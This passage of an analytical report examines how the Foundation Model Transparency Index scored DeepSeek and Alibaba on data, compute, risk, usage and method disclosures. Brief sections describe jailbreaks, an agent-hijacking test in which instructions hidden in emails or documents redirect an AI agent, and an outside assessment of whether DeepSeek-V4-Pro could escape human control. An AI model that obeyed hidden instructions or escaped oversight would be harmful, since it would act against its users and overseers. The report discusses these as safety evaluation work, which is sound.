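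Neither company named a public dataset or a web crawler. The FMTI team did find that the documentation for one older DeepSeek model mentions respecting robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should avoid. Another older DeepSeek model used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Someone had also asked DeepSeek on GitHub, a code-hosting site, for its crawler's name and got no reply. Website owners need the name to block that crawler while allowing others.

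The two companies named no suppliers of licensed data either. For Alibaba, the FMTI team found an article on the website of CCTV, China's state broadcaster, that pointed to a licensing deal with CCTV's parent, China Media Group. Alibaba's own documents contained nothing about it. A second indicator covers what a company pays for licensed data. A company can earn that point by stating that its contracts forbid it to disclose the terms, but neither company did so. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM disclosed its licensed sources, so these zeros are typical of the industry.

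### Alibaba's privacy policy

Two more indicators cover data from a company's own users, specifically which products supplied the most training data and how the company notified the users of those products.

Alibaba writes in the privacy policy for its chatbot, Qwen Chat, that it may use "de-identified user content" to improve its services, including its AI models. Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba zero on both indicators because the company "does not disclose which other products contribute usage data".

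This reason fits the first indicator well, because Alibaba runs shopping sites and a cloud business as well as a chatbot, and so has many other possible sources. It is a little less convincing for the second, because the scoring rules accept a link to a privacy policy as notice, and Alibaba had given acceptable notice for one product. But the indicator covers the five largest sources, and the scorers could not tell whether Qwen Chat was the only one. If it was, a sentence saying so would probably have earned both points.

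The policy is also only a statement of what Alibaba may do. It doesn't establish that any chats went into Qwen 3.

DeepSeek also scored zero on both indicators. Its privacy policy lists the data the company collects, including prompts, uploaded files and chat history, but the scorers found that it didn't identify the products whose data DeepSeek used in training.

### Who did the human work?

Three indicators cover people who write or label training data: who supplied the work, what instructions they received, and their working conditions. To earn the point for working conditions, a company must disclose the pay, every country where at least a quarter of the workers are, and any labor protections, or disclose that it doesn't know. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero on all three indicators.

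Alibaba at least described one task done by human annotators. To make reasoning examples for Qwen3, it had an earlier model, QwQ-32B, write several answers to each question. When the model kept failing, human annotators judged the answers. The scorers could not tell whether these annotators were the only people involved or whether they worked for Alibaba. The Qwen3 report gives no information about their instructions, pay, location or protections.

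The scorers reported finding no information for DeepSeek on any of the three indicators. But other entries in the same transparency report do mention human workers. Annotators cleaned up some of the first reasoning examples for R1, and the V3 technical report credits a group of contributors for data annotation. That suggests DeepSeek's own staff did at least part of the work. This still doesn't meet the indicator's requirements, because DeepSeek didn't say whether it also hired outside contractors.

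In the 2024 edition, several companies said they used no human labor to create training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba both describe human annotators in their papers, so they could not truthfully have said the same.

Both companies were much more open about data written by models. Alibaba explained that a Qwen2.5 vision model extracted text from PDF documents, that Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder generated math and coding material, and that the synthetic text came to trillions of tokens. DeepSeek described the few thousand examples it used to stabilize the start of R1's reinforcement learning, some of which came from an experimental model called R1-Zero. Each company earned two points for these disclosures, but readers still cannot find out what the human annotators were paid.

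### What the data contained

Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice the 14.8 trillion used in DeepSeek-V3's main training stage. The Qwen3 report divides the total into more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion of higher-quality text with more science, code and reasoning, and hundreds of billions from long documents.

Each company earned only one data properties point, for data size, and scored 20%. That was enough to tie with Meta for third place, behind IBM and Writer. The other eight companies earned no points in this subdomain.

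The indicators on languages and subjects require developers to report proportions. Alibaba published a list of 119 languages and dialects, but the FMTI requires the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the text, and a description of how the company identified the languages. DeepSeek wrote only that it had expanded coverage beyond English and Chinese. On subjects, DeepSeek mentioned a higher ratio of math and programming, and Alibaba named a few broad categories. Alibaba could presumably be more precise, because it reports labeling more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value, safety and other qualities.

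Neither company met either of the last two data properties indicators, which are harder to satisfy. They require a company to name an independent organization with direct access to its training data, and to publish enough detail for outsiders to assemble the same data.

The scores for data processing are less consistent. DeepSeek earned two of the three points for a general statement on its policy page about what it filters out, and missed the third because it didn't explain how the filters work. Alibaba earned nothing, although it described its labeling system and explained how one model extracted text from PDFs and another cleaned it up. The scorers correctly objected that Alibaba didn't give specific methods or describe how it processed ordinary text. But the rules require a company to disclose all of its methods, and DeepSeek's general statement hardly does that, so DeepSeek would have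 lost a point or two under a stricter reading.

### Why GPU hours did not count as total compute

DeepSeek earned 44% of the compute points. Only IBM and Writer scored higher, with 100% each. Most of DeepSeek's points came from its figures for GPU hours (one chip running for one hour). DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour when it estimated V3's cost.

| Training step | GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
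|---|---|---|
| Main training of V3 | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training of V3 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Developing R1 from V3-Base | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

DeepSeek also disclosed that it used 2,048 chips for V3 and 512 for R1. These figures earned the points for training time, hardware and internal allocation. The fourth point, for the compute provider, came from the V3 report's reference to "our cluster".

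The total compute indicator requires developers to disclose the number of calculations, usually in floating-point operations (FLOPs). GPU hours measure how long the chips ran, but the number of calculations also depends on how fast the chips are and how much of their capacity the training used. The scorers noted that outsiders could estimate the total from the GPU hours, but DeepSeek got no point because it hadn't published an estimate.

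The scorers were more lenient on training time, which a company must give in both hardware hours and calendar time. DeepSeek reported 180,000 GPU hours and 3.7 days per trillion tokens, from which the scorers calculated that V3's main training took 55 days. Treating training time differently from compute is reasonable, because this calculation used only DeepSeek's own numbers, while converting GPU hours to FLOPs requires an outside assumption about how efficiently the chips ran.

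There is a simpler way to estimate total compute. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of training tokens by the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and then by six. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

For the largest Qwen 3 model, which uses 22 billion parameters per token, the same rule gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. These figures are rough and leave out the later stages of training. But the FMTI accepts estimates to one significant figure if the company explains its method, so either company could have earned the point with a short calculation covering all the stages.

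The next indicator covers all the computation that went into building the model, including experiments and abandoned attempts. Outsiders can't estimate this total the same way, and only IBM and Writer disclosed it.

Alibaba earned 11% of the compute points, which is the median. Its single point was for naming its compute provider. The evidence was a help page stating that Alibaba Cloud developed Qwen, which doesn't quite establish where the training took place. The Qwen3 report gives no overall training time. Instead, it reports that a new method for training the smaller models needed a tenth of the GPU hours of the older one, and it includes some figures for an 8-billion-parameter model.

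### Energy, carbon and water

Neither company disclosed the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training, and neither did eight others. Only IBM, Writer and Meta disclosed anything on these three indicators. Meta reported emissions equivalent to 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide for Llama 4, before counting its purchases of renewable energy.

Neither company could easily use the exemption for figures that a supplier holds, because DeepSeek trained on its own cluster and Alibaba is itself a cloud provider.

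### Cost, staff and training code

DeepSeek published estimated training costs of $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1, but the scorers gave it zero on model cost because both figures cover only the computing for the training itself, at market rental prices. The estimates leave out salaries, data and other non-computing costs.

In its answer, IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which the final pre-training run accounted for $2 million. The rest went on data processing, experiments and post-training. DeepSeek may have divided its spending differently, so we can't multiply its figure by five. But $5.576 million was not the full cost of developing V3, and the zero on this indicator seems fair. Alibaba published no cost figure.

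The other missing points were for an organizational chart and for training code. Both companies list the contributors to their papers, and DeepSeek's V3 report sorts them into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. To earn the organizational chart point, a company also has to disclose its team structure and the number or share of people on each team. The scorers found no training code from either company.

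### Would newer documents earn more points?

DeepSeek released V4, its next major model after the V3 series, in April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the smaller version, V4-Flash, was trained on 32 trillion tokens and the larger, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion. Those figures would keep the index point for data size. DeepSeek also says it removed mass-produced and template-based web pages, because models can deteriorate when they learn from too much machine-generated text. The report lists the main types of data, such as math, code, web pages and long documents, but gives no percentages. It also names no specific datasets or license sources, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes.

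DeepSeek may have become less open about compute. The V4 report's abstract, introduction and description of the training setup contain no GPU hours, chip counts or costs. If DeepSeek hasn't published these figures elsewhere, it would lose three of its four compute points in a new assessment. The rule of thumb still works for V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token. It gives about 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly three times the figure for V3.

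DeepSeek's V4 model card (2026) has a little more about data acquisition. It repeats the earlier statements about public and licensed data, so it still doesn't separate crawling from existing datasets. DeepSeek also states in the card that its research team produces the question-and-answer examples for later training, and that a small portion may be based on user input. A lenient scorer might award a new point for identifying the research team as the source of human-generated data. The card doesn't describe instructions, pay or protections, or identify the products that supply the user input.

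DeepSeek has since updated V4-Flash with further training. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the updated model's training data as undisclosed.

Alibaba's position looks weaker. It announced Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, but *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen* (2026), a paper about estimating models' training data, notes that no technical report on the Qwen3.8 family had appeared on the preprint server arXiv by November. Without a report like Qwen3's, Alibaba would keep the five upstream points it earned from that report only if it gave the same details in blog posts or model cards.

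### The EU's required summary

The European Union now requires some of this information by law. Under Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including those that release their weights openly, must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the official form as a "common minimal baseline", and the Commission's *General FAQ* says providers must use it.

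*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the form's three parts. In the first, the company identifies itself, the model and the broad types of data. In the second, it lists its sources, with separate entries for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. A good summary would therefore help with many of the FMTI's data acquisition indicators, but little with those on pay, compute, energy or cost.

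The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when it took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply. R1 and Qwen 3 are in that group, so neither company is late with a summary for the model the FMTI scored. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8 came out later and do not get the extension.

In the first months, up to January 12, 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five published summaries, none from a major developer. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that some companies had instead put a paragraph or two about data in their other documentation. By early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries. The AI Office was also investigating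 whether companies had complied, and any that had not could face fines.

DeepSeek has published a summary for V4. The lab gave it D+ for both transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). Of the 64 graded summaries, only those for Midjourney's models and Microsoft's Phi-4 got lower transparency grades. Most of the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic also got D+ for usefulness. Three Chinese companies that the FMTI did not score also published summaries and got better transparency grades than DeepSeek. Tencent and MiniMax received C+, and ByteDance received C.

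High scorers on the FMTI don't always publish summaries. The lab found none for several recent models from IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers on the index, and lists those models among 46 that appear to need one.

No Alibaba model appears among the published summaries or the missing ones. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, so Alibaba's absence doesn't show whether it has published one. Alibaba needs to publish a summary for Qwen3.8 if it offers the model in the EU.

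## What was missing on evaluation, risk and use after release?

Half of the FMTI's 100 indicators cover how a company tests its model, which risks it considers, and what happens once people use it. DeepSeek earned 11 of these 50 points and Alibaba earned 10. Both published many results on their models' capabilities, but very little on the risks or who was using the models.

| Subdomain | Indicators | DeepSeek | Alibaba | What earned the points |
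|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 4 | 2 | 2 | List of capabilities, capability tests |
| Risks | 5 | 1 | 0 | List of risks |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 1 | 0 | List of mitigations |
| Usage data | 5 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Impact | 7 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 7 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Model behavior policy | 4 | 3 | 2 | Desired responses, visible reasoning; for DeepSeek also the system prompt |
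| Downstream mitigations | 5 | 0 | 2 | Protections for outside developers and for businesses |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 3 | 3 | Permitted users, permitted uses, enforcement |
| Accountability | 3 | 1 | 1 | Government commitments |
| Total | 50 | 11 | 10 | |

### Why published benchmark scores weren't reproducible

DeepSeek tested R1 on 18 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) that cover general knowledge in English and Chinese, coding, competition math and following instructions. Alibaba tested Qwen 3 on a similar range and added tests in dozens of languages. Both companies earned the point for capability tests, but neither earned the point for letting outsiders repeat them.

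To earn the reproducibility point, a company has to release open-source code and prompts that reproduce all of its capability results. Naming a public benchmark isn't enough, because benchmark results also depend on how the company ran the test. Alibaba, for example, removed a sentence from the prompt of one coding test so that Qwen 3 could reason more freely. It ran each problem from a math competition 64 times and averaged the results, and it used only a tenth of the questions in two multilingual tests. Alibaba disclosed all this in its technical report, but an outsider without the code wouldn't know which tenth it used. Alibaba also ran four tests of its own that, as far as Stanford CRFM could tell, are not public.

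On two benchmarks of open-ended writing, DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to compare R1's answers with those of other models. DeepSeek said it kept the benchmarks' original settings, but the scorers found no code or prompts for any of its tests.

This is less of a problem for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone with enough hardware can run the public benchmarks on R1 or Qwen 3. But if their scores differ from the developer's, they can't easily tell whether the prompt, the sampling or a mistake caused the difference.

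Without the training data, outsiders can't measure how much it overlaps with the test data. A model trained on the test questions may remember the answers, and its score then overstates its ability. The FMTI requires companies to disclose the overlap for every benchmark they report and how they measured it, such as by searching the training text for strings of words from the test. None of the 13 companies earned this point, not even IBM. Alibaba had published overlap figures for Qwen2, so it knew how to measure this. For Qwen 3, it wrote only that it had removed some reasoning examples that looked too similar to possible validation questions.

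### DeepSeek's two points for risks and mitigations

DeepSeek earned one point for risks and one for mitigations, 20% of the points available in each subdomain. Alibaba earned none in either. DeepSeek's two points were for lists and didn't require any test results.

DeepSeek's list of risks comes mainly from a policy page, which covers false answers, privacy, copyright, data security, harmful content, bias and discrimination. The page does not list cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control over AI, the dangers that companies' safety frameworks usually focus on. The FMTI doesn't score companies on which risks they choose to consider, so the omission did not lower DeepSeek's score.

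DeepSeek earned the mitigation point for a short passage in the R1 paper. In it, DeepSeek explains that it gave R1 a second round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and harmless, and checked the model's whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content. The same passage also earned DeepSeek the point for describing how it wants the model to respond. DeepSeek didn't earn the point for matching each mitigation to a risk, because it hadn't specified which harms the training was meant to reduce.

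The scorers found no systematic list of risks from Alibaba and no information about mitigations. Alibaba labels training text for safety, but the mitigations indicator covers only measures taken in post-training.

Neither company earned any of the other eight points in these two subdomains.

| Missed indicator | What would have earned the point |
|---|---|
| Risk tests | Numerical results for most of the listed risks, published with the model |
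| Reproducible risk tests | Open-source code and prompts |
| Outside evaluation before release | The evaluators' names, the terms and any payment, or a statement that there were none |
| Contracted risk evaluators | How many of each kind, or a statement that there were none |
| Mitigations matched to risks | The main risk that each measure addresses |
| Effect of mitigations | Risk test results before and after the measures |
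| Reproducible mitigation tests | Open-source code and prompts |
| Protection against theft of weights | The security measures, or a statement that there were none |

The standard is also stricter for risk tests than for capability tests. A company gets the capability point for any clear evaluation of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but it gets the risk point only if its tests cover most of the risks on its own list.

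The difference between a capability and a risk isn't always clear. DeepSeek lists false answers as a risk, and one of its capability benchmarks, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions. One of Alibaba's own tests checks whether Qwen 3 can detect a false premise in a question. Counting these as risk tests would not have changed either company's score, because SimpleQA covers only one of DeepSeek's listed risks and Alibaba had no list of risks to test against.

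In the index's release subdomain, both companies also scored zero on risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company would delay, change or cancel a release. A company can earn this point even by disclosing that it has no explicit thresholds, but neither did.

### Safety results published after R1's release

DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in September 2025, eight months after the model's release on January 20, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed R1 paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek compared R1 with other companies' models on public safety benchmarks and on a test of its own. It also tested R1 in many languages and against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

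DeepSeek concluded that R1 on its own was moderately safe, about as safe as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1 safer with the filter used on its own services, which flags conversations by keyword and has V3 review them. Downloaded copies of R1 don't include that filter, so the lower rating applies when people run the model themselves. DeepSeek acknowledges in the paper that a jailbroken R1 can give dangerous instructions and that further training can weaken a public model's safeguards.

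In its FMTI report on DeepSeek, Stanford CRFM cites the supplement on data acquisition, synthetic data and cost. But it marks risk tests as "Not disclosed", saying that DeepSeek provided no information about them.

The zero is defensible because companies have to publish their risk results when they release the model. That rule is especially sensible for open models, because people started building on R1 in January and DeepSeek couldn't recall the copies they had downloaded. But the scorers didn't mention timing, and the reason they gave was wrong by the time they finalized the scores.

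The filter might also have earned DeepSeek a point on another indicator, which covers how a company protects its own products from jailbreaks and other malicious prompts. The FMTI's sample answer for that indicator describes a content filter that checks what users type. The scorers gave DeepSeek zero, citing only a mention of safety monitoring in its privacy policy. With both points, DeepSeek would have scored 34 and still ranked eighth.

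### Who uses the models?

Alibaba and DeepSeek both scored 0% on the 12 indicators covering usage data and impact. Alibaba had published more than DeepSeek, but not in the form the FMTI requires.

Alibaba had announced 300 million downloads of Qwen models, more than 100,000 derivative models made by others, and over 90,000 business deployments. It said its AI assistant app, Quark, had more than 200 million users in China. It also named customers, including Xiaomi and AstraZeneca, and reported a partnership with the government of Sarawak in Malaysia.

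These numbers are more useful for publicity than for assessing the model's effects. The FMTI requires the number of queries per month for each main distribution channel, the monthly active users of the top five products, and the split between consumers and businesses. Alibaba's download figure is a running total for the whole Qwen family, and its user figure covers one product. Alibaba didn't disclose whether the customers it named were its largest.

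For DeepSeek, the scorers found a download count on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and a list of outside apps that had integrated its models. DeepSeek's website also names its own app, chatbot and API, but the scorers couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

Both companies came close to a sufficient answer on data retention. DeepSeek promises in its privacy policy to delete or anonymize personal data that it no longer needs, and Alibaba Cloud's policy also covers retention. But neither company disclosed what happens to a model already trained on data that a user wants deleted. A single sentence could be enough, for example that the company removes the data before it next retrains the model.

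### What an open-weight developer can know

The FMTI makes some allowance for usage that an open-weight developer can't see, and most of the missing information concerns the company's own services and policies anyway.

| What the FMTI requires | Can an open-weight developer provide it? |
|---|---|
| Monthly queries for each main distribution channel | Only for its own app and API |
| Monthly users of its own products | Yes |
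| Largest outside products that use the model | Often not, but it can earn the point by disclosing that it lacks the data |
| Usage by country | Partly, and a partial answer is enough |
| Split between consumers and businesses | Yes, because only channels with usage data count |
| Rules of a bug bounty | Yes |
| Procedure for reporting incidents | Yes, though it may never hear about incidents involving private copies |
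| Policy on legal action against researchers | Yes |
| Summary of user feedback | Yes, for its own services |

Only one of the 12 usage and impact indicators, the one on monthly queries, clearly requires figures that an open-weight developer can't have, so open weights explain at most one of the 12 zeros for each company. IBM also released its weights, and its total of 95 means it earned at least 31 of the 36 downstream points.

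### Reporting flaws and incidents

The seven monitoring indicators cover how a company finds out about problems after release and what it does about them. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 0% on these too, although the points depend mostly on written policies.

A bug bounty rewards outsiders for finding flaws. To earn this point, a company has to publish which flaws qualify, which don't, how to submit a report and what the reward is. A company earns a separate point for a responsible disclosure policy, which tells people where to report a flaw and what happens next, such as how long to wait before making it public. The scorers found neither kind of policy from either company.

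Two more indicators cover incidents, one for security breaches and the other for people using the model to cause harm. The company must explain how to report an incident, how quickly it will respond, and when it will publish the outcome. DeepSeek has a "report a vulnerability" button on its website that opens an email to its security team, but it hadn't published what it does with the reports, so it scored zero on both indicators.

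Both companies let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, but they missed the feedback point because they published no summary of user complaints. They also disclosed nothing about working with government bodies to test their models after release.

The last of the seven concerns safe harbors, which are promises some companies make not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith for flaws. A company earns the point by describing its policy clearly, even if the policy offers no protection.

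DeepSeek's terms of use forbid people to probe or test its systems for vulnerabilities without permission. The scorers gave it zero because the terms "deny the ability to carry out vulnerability research". This is an odd objection in a transparency index because it concerns the policy itself rather than how much DeepSeek disclosed. A better reason would have been that the ban covers networks and software but doesn't make clear how DeepSeek would treat someone who jailbreaks R1 for research.

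Alibaba's terms for Qwen Chat ban jailbreaking and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads). The scorers quoted those terms under acceptable use, but gave Alibaba a zero on the safe harbor indicator and recorded that it had provided no information. The zero is still reasonable because the terms don't mention researchers.

Researchers can avoid these bans by testing a downloaded copy of the model, but they still need permission to test the services themselves, including any filters the company has added.

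### Rules for users and for the model

Each company earned three of the five points for acceptable use policies, which set out who may use the model and for what. DeepSeek bars people and countries under export sanctions from using its API, and Alibaba restricts its chatbot to adults. Both publish long lists of banned uses. Alibaba's includes political campaign content and misinformation, while DeepSeek's includes harassment and instructions for crimes.

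The third point was for explaining how the company enforces its rules. DeepSeek lists warnings, restricted functions, account bans and reports to the authorities. Alibaba wrote only that it may use automated monitoring to identify violations and act on them. A single line about closing accounts doesn't earn the point under the FMTI's rules, and Alibaba's answer is hardly longer, so the scorers were generous in giving it the point. Neither company published how often it enforces its rules.

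These policies apply to the companies' own services. The MIT and Apache licenses for the weights contain no such restrictions, so someone DeepSeek bans from its API can still download R1. Neither company lost a point for this, because "no restrictions" is an acceptable description of who may use a model under the FMTI.

Both companies also failed to earn the point for explaining how their rules differ by region. For DeepSeek, the scorers quoted two documents with different bans. The terms of use mostly ban material such as hate speech, pornography and incitement to violence. A separate user agreement also bans content that opposes the principles of China's constitution, subverts the socialist system or undermines the state's religious policy. The scorers couldn't tell from DeepSeek's documents whether its rules depend on where the user is.

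DeepSeek earned three of the four points for model behavior, and Alibaba earned two. Neither earned the point for disclosing what the model itself may and may not do. A list of things users may not request doesn't fully disclose this, since the model might comply anyway. Testing R1 or Qwen 3 can show outsiders what it refuses, but not which refusals the developer intended.

Only Alibaba earned points for safeguards offered to customers, and the scorers were not entirely consistent about which cloud services counted. They accepted Alibaba Cloud's moderation service, which filters content such as pornography and verbal abuse but isn't specific to Qwen. They rejected its tools for identifying AI-generated images and adding watermarks because it wasn't clear that these worked on Qwen 3's output, which seems right, since Qwen 3 produces only text. Neither company earned the point for documentation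 on responsible use.

In the accountability subdomain, both missed the points for an oversight body and for whistleblower protection. Both earned the point for government commitments, but DeepSeek's entry includes a warning against using such pledges to compare companies, because China relies more on formal legislation and regulatory oversight than on voluntary commitments.

### A count of 857 Chinese releases

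The FMTI scores one model per company, so it can't show whether R1 and Qwen 3 were typical. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a wider review in October 2026. It covered 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai).

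SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 of 857 releases (3.6%). Only nine releases (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for that particular model.

For 22 of the 31 releases, then, the results weren't available at launch. R1 was not unusual in this respect.

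The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies averaged 95 releases each in less than six years, so the count must include many minor updates and small variants. A company that published thorough tests of its flagship but nothing on a dozen smaller versions would have a low percentage. The 3.6% is a poor guide to how often Chinese companies publish results for their most important models. But the companies averaged only one result each available at launch in nearly six years, which is very low even if we ignore minor releases.

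The companies may have run tests that they didn't publish, or shared results only with regulators. Some outside tests also produce no public results for named models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025, including two of DeepSeek's. CAICT's tests found high risks in some Chinese models, but it didn't name the models in most of the results it reported, according to the newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

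Outside evaluators sometimes publish results that the developer hasn't. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that the developer had reported no results on agent security benchmarks. CAISI ran its own test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an AI agent reads. It picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation and measured how often the agent carried out the attacker's task. Such tests help people understand a model, but under the FMTI's rules they don't count toward the developer's score.

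### Safety disclosures since September 2026

Several Chinese companies have published more about safety since SemiAnalysis's count ended. The most substantial example is Tencent's Hy4, launched on November 4, 2026. Its system card, a document about a model's tests, risks and safeguards, has 81 pages and includes independent evaluations of severe risks. Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include such evaluations, according to the Bloomberg opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful for attacks, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026).

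Tencent did not publish the system card on launch day but announced that it would release the card and the weights "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). Under a strict reading of the FMTI's timing rule, Tencent could lose the point for risk tests over even a short delay, although publishing the card together with the weights would meet the rule's purpose for anyone who planned to download the model.

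The other measures Thorbecke lists are harder to translate into points. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship. Both measures could earn mitigation points if the companies documented them properly. Zhipu did security reviews of GLM-5.3 and then released the weights in stages, which could earn the point for describing the stages of a release.

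DeepSeek commissioned an outside organization to assess whether V4-Pro could escape human control. This risk was missing from the list that earned DeepSeek a point in 2025. V4 became available in April 2026, so the assessment would count as a pre-release evaluation under the FMTI only if it was done before then. DeepSeek would also have to name the evaluator and disclose what it paid and who decided whether to publish the results.

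## How much did the index's own method lower the scores?

Companies that wrote their own transparency report scored more than twice as high, on average, as companies whose report the FMTI team wrote. The team wrote the reports for both Chinese companies (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

| Who wrote the report | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54.1 |
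| The FMTI team | Anthropic 46, **DeepSeek 32**, **Alibaba 26**, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 25.0 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba came second and third among the six, both above that group's average.

When a company did not take part, the FMTI team had to work from what the company had already published. The seven companies that took part had four weeks, and up to two more on request, to collect information from their staff and clear it for release. They could therefore disclose things that no outside search would have found, such as how many people worked on each part of the model.

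The process did bring out new information, such as how some companies protect model weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of the 16 companies that signed voluntary commitments to the White House had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures.

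Participants also received a sample answer for every indicator, and IBM almost always followed their format. The scorers seem to have overlooked DeepSeek's risk test results, but IBM put its own directly into its report, where they were hard to miss.

### Points for saying "we don't"

Few companies would say unprompted that they have no whistleblower policy, but saying so on the form can earn them points.

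DeepSeek missed 68 indicators. Under the scoring rules in Stanford CRFM's report on DeepSeek, a company can earn the point on 22 of these by stating that it doesn't do or have what the indicator covers. DeepSeek could not truthfully have said that for six of them, because it trains R1 to avoid harmful answers, filters its chatbot and enforces its terms of use. If it had nothing to report on the other 16, one sentence on each would have raised its score from 32 to 48, above Anthropic's. Alibaba missed 14 of the same 16 and would have reached 40 if it also had nothing to report on them and had said so.

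Both figures are upper limits, because the companies probably have some of these policies and would have had to describe those in detail. Companies that fill in the form may also leave some questions unanswered. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30.

### How much of the gap comes from the route?

The 29-point gap between the two groups overstates the effect of writing a report, because the groups differ in other ways. All four enterprise-focused companies (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) wrote their own reports. Without them, the company-written reports average 35.7, and the gap falls to under 11 points.

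The gap is also concentrated in the upstream domain, where companies whose reports the team wrote earned only about a quarter as many points as the others. On 20 upstream indicators, only company-written reports scored any points, compared with five indicators in the model domain and eight in the downstream domain. DeepSeek did unusually well upstream, earning 11 points, while the six companies with team-written reports averaged fewer than four.

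What remains has two main explanations. Companies that took part could reveal unpublished facts, and companies that refused may be more secretive. Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing the groups on six indicators that depend on inherently public things: training and running code, open weights, a change log, terms of use, visible reasoning and documentation for responsible use. A company that has released these should get the points no matter who writes the report.

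The company-written group averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the team-written group averaged 3.5. DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned four, missing the points for code and documentation. By this measure, they were a little more open than the rest of the team-written group and a little less open than the companies that took part.

The team-written group earned 77% as many of the six points as the other group. If that ratio had held across the whole index, the team-written group would have averaged about 41 instead of 25. By this rough estimate, about 13 points of the gap between the groups would reflect a lower willingness to disclose, and the other 16 would come from the index's method.

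But this estimate depends heavily on two indicators, change logs and terms of use. All 13 companies earned the points for both, which makes the groups look more alike. Without these indicators, the route accounts for only about 7 points.

The check has another weakness, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The averages imply that all seven company-written reports earned the points for both visible reasoning and documentation, while the team-written ones earned 7 of the 12 available. A company can earn the documentation point by stating that it provides no documentation, so this indicator doesn't measure only public material. For DeepSeek, the scorers noted some usage recommendations on Hugging Face but found no "acknowledgement of lack of documentation". The form may therefore have helped participants even on the indicators meant to exclude its influence.

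A better test would score the same company both ways in the same year, but nobody has done this. The closest case is Anthropic, which wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 5 points. Over the same period Google lost 6 points, Amazon 2 and OpenAI 14, although all three wrote their own reports in both years. The change didn't obviously lower Anthropic's score, but Anthropic had worked extensively with the FMTI team on the 2025 report, so it wasn't a typical non-participant.

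DeepSeek and Alibaba were scored without filling in the form themselves, which probably lowered their scores. The evidence is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from a few points to more than 15, and it can't show how either company would have filled in the form.

### Searching in two languages

A search can also miss what a company has published. Wan and colleagues worried that English-language Google searches would find less about Chinese companies, so a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching for DeepSeek and Alibaba.

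The AI agent provided another check. It could make up to ten web searches per indicator and read PDFs. The table shows the number of indicators on which each search found more relevant information than the other.

| Domain | DeepSeek: agent found more | DeepSeek: people found more | Alibaba: agent found more | Alibaba: people found more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
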